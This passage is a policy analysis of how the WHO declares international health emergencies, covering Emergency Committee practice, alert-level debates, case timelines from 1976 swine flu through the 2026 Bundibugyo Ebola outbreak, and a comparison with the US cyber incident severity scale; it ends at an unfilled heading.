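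An Emergency Committee is a group of experts whom the Director-General convenes for a particular event. Under Article 12, a Director-General who thinks a PHEIC is occurring first consults the affected state. If they agree, the Director-General needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, but the Director-General makes the decision and can declare a PHEIC over the state's objections.

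For years, Directors-General waited for a committee to meet before they declared an emergency. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* recounts, for instance, that the first committee met on the day of the first declaration. The current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has relied less on committees. In 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although his committee had not recommended one. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before any committee had met. He told a WHO briefing on May 20 that this was a first. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him.

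WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons and shows how much evidence he thought sufficient. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. There were another 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, and clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across Ituri. He inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than the confirmed count, and noted that this species of Ebola virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. The international risk was easier to show because the disease had already crossed a border.

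He acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the number of infections and treated them as a reason for concern. In January 2020, by contrast, the WHO had put off a decision on COVID-19 because it had too little information from China. The definition allows either approach because it doesn't specify how sure the Director-General has to be.

### What a declaration can and cannot compel

Declaring a PHEIC gives the WHO very little power over governments. States have to watch for outbreaks and report them with or without a declaration. The declaration mainly adds temporary recommendations, which the IHR define as non-binding advice.

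In May 2026 the WHO advised the two affected countries to screen departing travellers and to keep exposed people from travelling abroad for 21 days. It told all other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then use unmonitored crossings. Only governments could carry out this advice, under their own laws. Article 43 of the IHR also lets states impose their own travel restrictions to protect health, and the 2021 review committee saw a tension between that right and the WHO's advice against such restrictions.

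Some duties depend on a declaration. Under the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products during a public health emergency of international concern, for example by assessing needs and helping to expand production when states ask. States must support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". In *The Amendments to the International Health Regulations Are Not a Breakthrough* (Think Global Health, 2024), the legal scholar David Fidler calls the states' duties weak and full of loopholes.

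The WHO also has little money of its own to spend on an emergency. Three days after declaring the Ebola emergency, Tedros announced another $3.4 million from a contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. A PHEIC therefore works mostly by persuading governments and donors to act, and they are more likely to do so if they trust the judgement behind it.

### How consistently have committees applied the criteria?

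*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the official statements from all 66 committee meetings between 2009 and January 2020. The meetings concerned nine events, from H1N1 influenza to COVID-19. For each statement, the paper recorded which of the three criteria the committee had cited, explicitly or by implication, how the committee had explained its advice, and other factors, such as gaps in knowledge and upcoming mass gatherings.

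They found that committees often failed to say which criteria an event met, and that they interpreted the same criterion differently from one event to the next:

| Criterion | One interpretation | A different interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | H1N1 and Zika: lack of knowledge about the virus helped make the event extraordinary | MERS and COVID-19: the viruses were new and poorly understood, but committees never called the events extraordinary |
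| Risk of international spread | Polio: the coming Hajj pilgrimage was a reason to continue the emergency | MERS: the committee did not cite the Hajj as adding to the risk |
| Need for a coordinated response | H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa: it was enough that the event needed coordination | Ebola in the Congo, early 2018: the existing response was already good, so no declaration was necessary |

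The overall conclusions were inconsistent too. The committee on Zika recommended a PHEIC without mentioning the risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response. The committee on yellow fever advised against one, although it said that the outbreaks threatened other states and needed more international support. In June 2019 the committee on a later Ebola outbreak in the Congo called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that it had spread to Uganda and asked other countries for more money. The committee still concluded that it did not meet all three criteria.

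This is good evidence that the committees explained themselves badly but weaker evidence that they reasoned badly, because Mullen and colleagues read only the published statements, and officials sometimes said more at press conferences. Some statements were also very short. The first one on H1N1 was 217 words long, and researchers have read it differently. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the committee had found the event extraordinary, but a 2025 follow-up, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found no explicit statement to that effect.

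The follow-up covered 101 statements up to November 2023 and found the same inconsistency but better explanations. Statements averaged about 1,000 words before COVID-19 and about 3,000 afterwards. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly. Mullen and colleagues had recommended that committees give the evidence for each criterion in turn, and Tedros did this in his Ebola decision. They had also recommended adding experts in global health law, since no committee had included any.

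### Should the consequences of declaring count?

Committees have also given reasons that aren't in the definition. During the Congo outbreak of 2018–20, one committee debated at length whether a PHEIC would help the response or have unintended consequences. It first advised against a declaration, partly because formal recommendations would not improve the response. When it changed its mind in July 2019, one stated reason was that the world needed to "take notice and redouble our efforts". At a later meeting, the COVID-19 committee advised continuing that emergency, partly to maintain global attention.

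Fidler argues that many disputes over PHEICs arose because Directors-General were reluctant to declare emergencies over events that met the definition. The legal objection to considering a declaration's effects, such as attracting donors or provoking border closures, is that the definition concerns the event and its risks, so those effects are outside a committee's remit. If a committee considers them anyway, it can reach almost any conclusion, and governments can't tell whether "not an emergency" means that the disease is under control or that the experts were worried about trade.

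Defenders of the committees emphasise discretion. In 2019 the epidemiologist Johan Giesecke responded to the controversy in *The Lancet* on behalf of a WHO advisory group. He stressed that the decision lies with the Director-General, according to KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*. The IHR gives this view some support. Article 12 lists the risk of interference with international traffic and "other relevant information" among the factors the Director-General must consider, and Article 2 says that responses should avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade.

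There is also a practical argument for discretion. If states that report outbreaks lose tourists and exports, other states will be slower to report the next one. An authority that ignored this would underestimate the harm of a false alarm, and might also do harm when the emergency was real.

Both sides have a point, and the conflict is partly avoidable. The Director-General needs to think about consequences, but a committee shouldn't say that the criteria are unmet when it means that declaring an emergency would do more harm than good. It could judge separately whether the criteria are met and whether a declaration would help, and publish both answers. Governments would then learn whether the experts thought the disease met the criteria, even when the Director-General decided not to declare an emergency.

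### The argument over a middle level

Another proposed solution was an intermediate alert, which a panel that reviewed the West African Ebola response suggested in 2015. The idea gained support in January 2020, when the COVID-19 committee split almost evenly and complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of a PHEIC. Some states later proposed a traffic-light system, in which the WHO could issue an amber warning before an event became a full emergency.

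Supporters expected an amber level to draw attention earlier and let countries prepare in proportion to the risk. It might also release money sooner, and governments might share information more readily if that didn't immediately raise the prospect of a PHEIC declaration and travel bans.

According to Devex, the 2021 review committee doubted that a middle level would help, because countries would still ignore the WHO's advice, which was the main problem. The committee also thought that a middle level would complicate assessments that were already difficult, and that it could mislead people when an event was still mild or confined to one region but needed global attention. It was also unclear who would set the level and what the WHO would then have to do. The committee proposed instead that the WHO publish its risk assessments more assertively, perhaps as a "World Alert and Response Notice"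 telling countries how to keep an event from becoming a global crisis.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, add that the WHO already warns states through its outbreak bulletins and an information site, and that another formal level of alert could make a PHEIC seem less urgent. They also doubt that an extra level would raise more money, since access to vaccines remained unfair even after the WHO declared a PHEIC over mpox.

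An amber level would probably have changed the dispute without ending it. In January 2020 a divided committee could have compromised on amber, but governments that did little after the PHEIC was declared a week later might have done even less after a weaker warning. Committees would also have had to argue over when to issue an amber alert as well as when to declare a PHEIC. A state afraid of travel bans would resist amber too, and a committee could use amber to put off deciding whether to declare a PHEIC.

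Still, these objections apply mainly to an alert level that only sends a message. If amber automatically released an agreed sum or sent a team of investigators, it would allow a cheap measure to start at a lower threshold, when it now has to wait for a PHEIC or for someone's goodwill. The drafts offered much less. One version proposed an "early action alert" consisting of information and non-binding advice, and the final text did not include even that as a formal level.

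### The pandemic emergency

States instead added a level above the PHEIC. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) defines a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
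- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

An event has to meet all four criteria, but a high risk of meeting the first three is enough. The Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are overwhelmed. In May 2026 Tedros decided that the Ebola outbreak didn't qualify. The WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low globally.

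The amendments took effect on September 19, 2025, but they don't bind states that rejected them in time, as the United States did that July. HIFA (2025), an online forum on health information, quotes Tedros as saying that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and that the United States had actively negotiated the changes.

Experts disagree about whether the new level matters. Fidler says it doesn't change how the IHR work, because the Director-General could already declare a PHEIC over a pandemic, and the new label creates no new duties for states. Zhang and Guo think it matters more than that. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect under the IHR, yet a later review found that most countries substantially stepped up their response only then. Zhang and Guo also argue that the amendments expand the WHO's powers, and that a pandemic emergency would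 activate parts of the separate Pandemic Agreement once it is in force, including those on sharing technology and distributing vaccines.

Fidler seems to be right about the IHR themselves. The new duties over health products that Zhang and Guo cite apply in any PHEIC, so they add no force to the higher level. The experience of March 2020 is also hard to interpret, because the virus had spread much further by then and governments might have acted whatever the WHO called it. The Pandemic Agreement is a better reason to think the higher level could matter, since specific commitments would depend on that level. A writer at the Center for Global Development sees a more modest benefit in clearer labels. A higher level doesn't help with the hard cases of 2019 and January 2020, when the dispute was over whether to declare an emergency at all.

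### Africa's separate power

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can also declare a health emergency for the continent. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* notes that it did so over mpox in 2024, before the WHO issued its own declaration.

A second authority gives some protection against missing an emergency, because a regional body can act while the WHO is still deciding, or when a threat is serious for one continent but not for the world. The two can also reasonably disagree about when to end an emergency. The WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025, while Africa CDC remained on alert because cases were still surging in several countries. Zhang and Guo worry that regional alerts within the WHO would fragment the response and weaken the duty of states in other regions to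 help.

Africa CDC may also be the first agency to try a middle alert level that comes with funding. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026) proposes lower alerts, such as a "Regional Public Health Concern", that would release some funds, technical help and supplies before the agency declared a continental emergency.

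## Have health emergencies been declared too early or too late?

Critics have accused health authorities of declaring emergencies both too early and too late. The complaints about false alarms concern influenza in 1976 and 2009. Since then, critics have usually complained that the WHO waited too long, and until 2026 they were mostly right.

### Two influenza alarms

In early 1976, two army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, came down with a flu-like illness. They carried a strain similar to the one that scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, as Sencer and Millar recount in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). In March, President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. Officials had to decide whether to act on thin evidence, as they do when considering an emergency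 declaration, although the campaign was not a formal declaration.

No pandemic followed. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports that about 45 million people received the vaccine and 450 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. That is one case per 100,000 vaccinated people, and some of those cases would have occurred without the vaccine. The government stopped the campaign in December, and David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), lost his job.

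The official review, Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised experts for overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, and officials for deciding more than they had to. Making a vaccine takes months, so there was a good case for starting production at once, but vaccinating everyone could have waited for signs that the virus was spreading. Officials tied the two decisions together and never settled what evidence would make them reconsider.

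Their reason for not simply stockpiling the vaccine was that flu might spread faster than health workers could give injections. Thirty years later, Sencer still argued that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. That is a fair defence of the decision in March, but a weaker one of the first injections in October, because by then the southern hemisphere had gone through a winter without an outbreak of the strain.

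The 2009 case differs because the pandemic was real. In April a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. Mexico was reporting deaths from severe pneumonia, and nobody knew how many mild cases the country had missed. The WHO declared its first PHEIC on April 25, a week after the US government had notified it. It announced a pandemic in June and ended the emergency in August 2010. The disease was milder than officials had feared, and critics said the WHO had overreacted. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO announced a pandemic, and were left with millions of unused doses.

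A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had also reviewed the 1976 campaign, published the official review in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticized the WHO for, among other things, failing to give a consistent measure of the disease's severity and keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the emergency.

*Coronavirus*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House (Clift, 2020), cites an estimate of 280,000 deaths worldwide from the 2009 virus. An event that killed so many people in so many countries clearly fits the definition of a PHEIC, so it is hard to call the declaration a false alarm. Officials overestimated the severity, but they could not have measured it in April. A better criticism is that they were slow to scale back the response as evidence of a milder disease came in.

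### The late declarations

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to the WHO in March 2014, and the WHO declared an emergency on August 8. By August 4 there had been 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries, according to UN News (2014). The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent review requested by the WHO's governing board, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. The panel thought the WHO had lacked independent and courageous decision-making in the early months. In its interim report, it said it was still unclear why warnings between May and July had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). A separate group of experts reached a similar conclusion, and one member, Ashish Jha of Harvard, called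 the cost of the delay "enormous" in The Week's *Ebola crisis*.

Clift suggests that the criticism over H1N1 may have made the WHO slower to declare an emergency over Ebola. If he is right, false alarms can discourage the authority as well as the public, and the studies of tornado warnings don't measure the effect on the authority. Another common reason to hesitate is the fear that countries will respond to a declaration with harmful restrictions. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found some support for this fear. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other restrictions that the WHO had not recommended, with serious economic and social consequences for the affected countries.

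The delay was even longer in the next large Ebola outbreak, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *When does a major outbreak become a Public Health Emergency* (Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley, 2020) traces the decisions. The Congolese government notified the WHO on August 1, 2018. An Emergency Committee advised against a declaration on October 17, when there were 216 confirmed cases and 139 deaths, and again in April 2019. The virus reached Uganda in June, but the committee still advised against a declaration, saying the Ugandan cases were "not unexpected". It changed its advice on July 17, after 2,501 cases and 1,668 deaths. Durrheim and colleagues argue that the outbreak had met the criteria by the second meeting, since the rules require only a risk of international spread.

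For COVID-19 the delay was much shorter, but the outbreak was growing much faster. China reported the cluster in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. When the committee met on January 22, 2020, mainland China had reported 309 cases and six deaths, and four other countries or territories had five cases between them. The next day there were 571 cases in China and ten elsewhere, but the committee couldn't agree and the Director-General, Tedros, decided to wait. When he declared an emergency on January 30, China had 7,736 confirmed cases and 21 other countries had 107. China's count had grown more than thirteenfold in a week, though some of that growth came from testing catching up with earlier infections.

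Mpox followed a similar course in 2022. Most outbreaks of this relative of smallpox had been in West and Central Africa, but in May it began to spread in Europe, mostly among men who have sex with men. In late June, when there were more than 3,500 cases outside the usual countries, the committee didn't reach a consensus and Tedros didn't declare an emergency. He declared one on July 23, when there were nearly 18,000 cases and the committee was still divided. Some members had worried that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, but an article in Think Global Health argued that a larger outbreak would make stigma more likely.

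The WHO's director-general declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, over a new variant spreading from the Congo. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Els Torreele, who wrote a later review of the response, as saying there had been clear signals in 2023 that cases were rising and the virus was spreading in new ways. Rich countries had vaccinated people after the first declaration, but the Congo, where the outbreak was centred, had no vaccine.

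### Ebola in 2026

The Ebola declaration of May 2026 was quick by comparison, so it is the best test so far of how much a fast decision can achieve.

The first suspected case known to officials was a health worker in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, who fell ill on April 24. The worker's body was taken to the mining town of Mongbwalu, and the health minister later said that it might have started the outbreak there, according to *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026). But the virus had probably arrived well before that. Three Red Cross volunteers from Mongbwalu are thought to have caught it on March 27 while handling dead bodies, according to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026). Genetic sequencing later suggested that the virus had been circulating since mid-February.

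On April 30, health workers' field tests in Bunia came back negative for the Zaire species of Ebola, which had caused most of the Congo's earlier outbreaks. This outbreak was caused by the rarer Bundibugyo species. The provincial laboratory had tested 20 samples on the GeneXpert platform, all of them negative, but WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) notes that the platform cannot detect Bundibugyo. Those results were no evidence against Bundibugyo, but they may have made Ebola of any kind seem less likely.

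On May 5 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that had killed four health workers within four days, according to its first outbreak bulletin, WHO (2026). A response team investigated on May 13. Samples had to travel to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which confirmed Bundibugyo virus on May 15. The Congolese government announced the outbreak that day, and Tedros declared an international emergency on May 17.

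US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the WHO was "a little late" in identifying the Ebola outbreak. Another US official complained that confirmation had taken ten days, and said the American response, then four days old, could have started ten days earlier, according to Parwaz Radio's *Rubio says WHO was 'a little late' on identifying Ebola outbreak*. Moving samples out of a conflict zone took up some of the time before confirmation. But Think Global Health (2026) reports that the WHO also waited for confirmation before saying anything in public.

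Waiting may have done some harm. On May 11 a Congolese man with severe symptoms entered a private hospital in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. He died on May 14, and his body went back across the border the same day. His test came back positive on May 15. An early public warning about an unexplained, highly lethal illness in Ituri might have led the hospital to isolate him sooner and handle the body differently. Such a warning would not have required declaring an emergency or even knowing which virus was responsible.

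When Tedros did declare an emergency, there were only ten confirmed cases in the two countries, and he treated the uncertainty about the true number as a reason to act. This turned out to be right, as the Congo had 321 confirmed cases by June 1.

The original statement wrongly listed a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of many millions on the other side of the country. A second test was negative, and on the day of the declaration the WHO replaced the sentence and published an editor's note giving both versions. The evidence still supported an emergency because it also included the confirmed cases in Kampala and the clusters of deaths in Ituri. An authority that acts on early evidence should expect some of it to be wrong, so it should check whether its decision would still hold if any one report proved wrong.

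Tedros declared the emergency before an Emergency Committee met. The committee's agreement on May 19 only mildly supports his judgement, since it had two more days of evidence and would have found it awkward to reverse a public declaration. Its agreement does suggest that consulting it first would have delayed the declaration by about two days without changing the decision. Bypassing a committee would have saved far more time in 2018, when the committee repeatedly advised against declaring an emergency.

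The temporary recommendations that followed set a very low threshold for the Congo's neighbours, which were to treat even one suspected case, one contact of a case or one cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency and investigate it within 24 hours. These countries could check a single case with few resources, and they had good reason to think the next unexplained fever might be Ebola.

Despite the quick declaration, the epidemic grew for months. These are the confirmed totals for the Congo, from the Think Global Health timeline, Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026) and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a series of bulletins:

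| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | New cases per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 321 | 48 | – |
| July 30 | 3,605 | 1,587 | 56 |
| August 26 | 5,794 | 2,786 | 81 |
| November 17 | 11,613 | 5,678 | 70 |
| December 2 | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

The daily average has fallen somewhat since August, but the outbreak is not contained. According to the WHO, 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before the mid-November bulletin happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients never got timely care. In August, Africa CDC estimated that the true scale could be three times the confirmed figures. Tedros has continued the emergency twice on his committee's advice, most recently on November 18.

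### How long each decision took

The delays below start when the authority that made the decision learnt of the outbreak, or in 1976 when a laboratory identified the strain.

| Event | Authority learns of it | Declaration | Delay | Cases known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, United States | Mid-February 1976 | March 24, 1976 (vaccination campaign announced) | About 6 weeks | More than 200 infections, estimated |
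| H1N1 influenza | April 18, 2009 | April 25, 2009 | 7 days | A few dozen confirmed |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 days | 1,711 |
| Ebola, Congo | August 1, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 days | 2,501 |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 days | About 7,800 confirmed |
| Mpox | May 7, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 77 days | Nearly 18,000 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 5, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 12 days | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

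The 2024 mpox emergency is missing because it had no comparable starting date. The virus had been present in the Congo for decades, and the new variant became apparent gradually.

The 2026 declaration came about three months after the first infections, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone alerted the WHO. According to Think Global Health, the outbreak was about five times as large when officials announced it as the West African outbreak had been in March 2014. So the WHO declared the emergency soon after learning of the outbreak, but long after the outbreak began.

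### Did the timing make a difference?

An earlier declaration saves lives only if it changes what governments and donors do and those changes slow the disease, and neither is guaranteed.

The COVID-19 emergency declaration is the best-known example of one that governments largely ignored. Many did little until March 2020. Clift counts at least 16 countries that announced lockdowns within a week of Tedros calling the outbreak a pandemic. He finds it hard to believe that the announcement had no effect, but suggests that Italy's nationwide lockdown on March 9 may also have influenced other governments.

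The week the WHO lost in January probably mattered little if governments were going to wait until March anyway. Critics might reply that governments took the hesitation as a sign not to worry. Durrheim and colleagues warn that delay can give governments and donors a false sense of security, because they can reason that no emergency means no need for a surge. But most governments didn't hurry even after the formal declaration, so they probably wouldn't have hurried if it had come a week earlier.

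According to Clift, the WHO held back the term "pandemic" partly because officials feared that governments would take it to mean containment had failed and would stop trying.

Declarations have more visible effects on aid, though pledges come much sooner than the money. After the WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an emergency in August 2014, the medical charity MSF responded that "statements won't save lives" (MSF, *Ebola*). The declaration evidently did not bring in enough political and financial support. According to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, highly visible action had become essential to raising that support by September, and a new United Nations mission helped to bring it in.

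Much the same happened in 2026. Donors made large pledges soon after the declaration, and by June 22 these came to more than $910 million for a plan that needed $517 million. But donors had disbursed less than $90 million, according to The Independent Panel's *Emergency Financing for the Ebola Outbreak* (2026). (The panel, co-chaired by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, first reviewed the response to COVID-19.) By late August donors had disbursed $333 million, but unevenly. Research and access to medical products had received $80 million, more than its whole budget, while clinical care had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed, the panel reported in *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). The panel warned that the published figures didn't always agree, and that the funding tracker left out more than $512 million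 announced by the United States. Still, it also heard reports of unpaid health workers, which suggests that money wasn't reaching everyone who needed it.

Showing that a declaration slowed a disease is harder still, because nobody can observe how the outbreak would have gone if the declaration had come earlier or later. Durrheim and colleagues say that the July 2019 declaration coincided with more resources and attention, "leading to a major reduction" in Ebola cases. Cases did fall, but the weekly count had peaked that spring. Global mpox cases also began to fall within weeks of the July 2022 declaration, but by then several rich countries were vaccinating people at risk, and many men had changed their behaviour. Officials tend to declare emergencies when an outbreak looks its worst, so cases will often fall afterwards whether or not the declaration helped.

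The WHO similarly says that declaring the 2024 mpox emergency mobilised critical resources, and reports that the proportion of patients in its African region who died fell from 5.6 to 0.5 percent by September 2025. Vaccines and better care probably helped. But the WHO also credits earlier detection, and finding more mild cases would lower the proportion even if nobody's chance of survival had improved.

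Comparing outbreaks doesn't settle the question either. The WHO took 350 days to declare the Ebola emergency of 2019, and that outbreak ended with about 3,300 confirmed cases. It took 12 days in 2026, and the outbreak has infected nearly four times as many people. This doesn't mean that delay is harmless, because responders in 2018 had an effective experimental vaccine against the Zaire species and began using it within days, whereas no approved vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo. The 2026 outbreak was also far larger when officials found it. *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (Nachega, Mbala-Kingebeni and colleagues, 2026) lists armed conflict, mistrust and weak health systems among the other barriers to control, though responders in 2018 faced these too.

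Uganda faced the same virus under the same declaration, but it announced the end of its outbreak on July 28, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to Langtree. Ugandan officials confirmed their first case four days after the patient entered hospital, and they were tracing and quarantining contacts before the WHO declared an emergency. They also postponed an annual religious celebration that can draw up to two million people. Uganda had no war in the affected area and only a few infections to trace, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that finding cases early, in a place where health workers can reach people, matters more than the date of an international declaration.

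A rough calculation supports this. Confirmed cases in the Congo doubled about every 17 days between June 1 and July 30. At that rate, an outbreak grows by about 9 percent in the two days that Tedros saved by not waiting for his committee. It grows by half in the ten days that the US official complained about, and about 25-fold in the roughly 11 weeks between mid-February and the alert on May 5.

The growth rate was probably different in the early months, and improved testing accounts for some of the rise over the summer. But the missing 11 weeks are so much longer than the other delays that these errors are unlikely to change the ranking of the delays. A test that could detect Bundibugyo virus in April would probably have done more good than any change to the WHO's procedures.

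The figure for the ten days also assumes that everything else would have happened ten days sooner. That is plausible for travel screening and sending staff, which can start soon after a declaration, but less so for anything that depended on more than the declaration. An earlier announcement would not have ended the fighting in Ituri, and it could have brought vaccine trials forward by only a few days. The trials of the first two candidates began in July and August.

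Slow declarations are still unacceptable. Declaring early has fairly small downsides, and even a moderate chance of speeding up the response can justify it when a disease is spreading. But the evidence that declarations change behaviour is mixed, and the evidence that they have slowed epidemics is weak. The West African Ebola epidemic is probably the strongest case for speed. Only about 6 percent of the eventual cases had occurred when the WHO declared an emergency, and the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel thought that control improved once people understood the full risk and mobilised resources. If that had happened in May or June 2014, the epidemic would very likely have been much smaller.

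### Is a declaration itself a sign of failure?

In October 2026 the Independent Panel went further and questioned the focus on when an emergency is declared. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, its report on mpox, argued that decades of neglect had allowed a known virus to become a global threat. Mpox had caused outbreaks in poor African communities for more than 50 years before it spread widely elsewhere in 2022. Its author, Torreele, described a declaration as a failure to stop an outbreak when and where it occurs. Cullinan quotes Clark as saying that by the time anyone declares an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people". They want governments to spend more on primary health care, on research into neglected diseases, and on helping communities detect outbreaks themselves.

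The argument fits mpox well. Doctors knew the disease, a vaccine existed, and warning signs were visible in 2023, more than a year before the second declaration. It also fits the Ebola outbreak of 2026, which spread for weeks while health workers had no test that could detect it.

The view that declaring an emergency reveals a failure applies less well to threats that nobody had a fair chance to prevent. In 2009, the WHO declared an emergency within a week of learning about a new virus, and it is hard to see what failure that revealed. Even when there has been a failure, a declaration may be the best remaining option. In *Statement by Helen Clark, Co-Chair of the Independent Panel*, Clark herself had commended Tedros for acting urgently in May, and Torreele accepts that someone has to say when an outbreak is out of control.

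Describing a declaration as an admission of failure could give officials another reason to put it off. Governments already fear that a declaration will bring travel bans, and committees have worried about stigma. It would be safer to blame officials for the neglect that came before, and to give them credit for declaring promptly once they know of the emergency.

In 2021 the panel called for a fund that could release money immediately in a health emergency, which would make the date of a declaration matter less. In June 2026 it noted that no such system existed yet. The WHO's own contingency fund provided $3.9 million in the first days of the Ebola emergency, less than 1 percent of what the response plan needed. If a larger fund could pay for tests and investigators after a credible alert, like the one on May 5, responders would not have to wait for a declaration.

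## How do cyber severity scales decide when a government steps in?

Cybersecurity agencies rank incidents on scales of five or six levels, and the rank helps decide which officials respond. The WHO, by contrast, has two formal levels of emergency, and critics spent years asking it to add another. The best-known cyber scale is American and came with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016 to define federal agencies' roles in a serious cyber incident.

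### The American scale

The levels below follow the wording published by US-CERT, the federal team that collected incident reports. "National interests" means public health and safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations and civil liberties. In levels 1 to 3, it also includes public confidence.

| Level | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
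| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely to affect national interests |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May affect them |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a "demonstrable impact" on them |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a "significant impact" on them |
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives |

An event at level 3 or above is a "significant cyber incident". The White House directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines this as an incident, or group of related incidents, that is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to the country. Officials therefore don't have to wait for the harm to happen, and the harm they expect doesn't have to be large.

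But they do have to think the harm is likely, which in ordinary English means more probable than not. The first few levels differ in how probable the harm is, and the higher ones mostly in how bad it would be. Read literally, the scale puts a 90 percent chance of modest damage at level 3 and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe at level 2. An authority that compared the expected losses from acting and from waiting would often rank the possible catastrophe higher.

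### What happens at level 3

Once an incident counts as significant, PPD-41 gives three agencies separate jobs. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads the threat response, which means investigating the incident and identifying and disrupting those behind it. The Department of Homeland Security, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), leads the effort to help victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. A private company that is attacked still runs its own recovery.

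The three usually meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include other agencies, foreign governments and companies. A level 3 rating doesn't create one automatically. The senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee. One is also formed if any two agencies that regularly sit on that committee request it. The directive requires a group only when a significant incident affects companies that Homeland Security has identified as running critical infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

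Forming a group gives nobody new powers. Each agency keeps its existing legal authority and control of its own staff and equipment. The group dissolves when the response no longer needs several agencies, and a review of its work is due within 30 days.

The government announced a group in December 2020 over the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to widely used network software. It formed others in March 2021, over attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, and in 2024, over Chinese hackers in American telephone networks. Officials have been willing to act on espionage alone, since none of these campaigns had cut off anyone's electricity. The government announced the SolarWinds group within days of the public disclosure. Customers had begun installing the tainted updates about nine months earlier, so nearly all of the delay came before detection,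 as with Ebola in 2026.

A level 3 rating is a fairly weak declaration because it brings coordination but no money. A separate law, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" and open a dedicated fund. According to CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), one requirement is that other resources are likely to be insufficient. The declaration ends after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it or ends it sooner.

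### Are these rules still in force?

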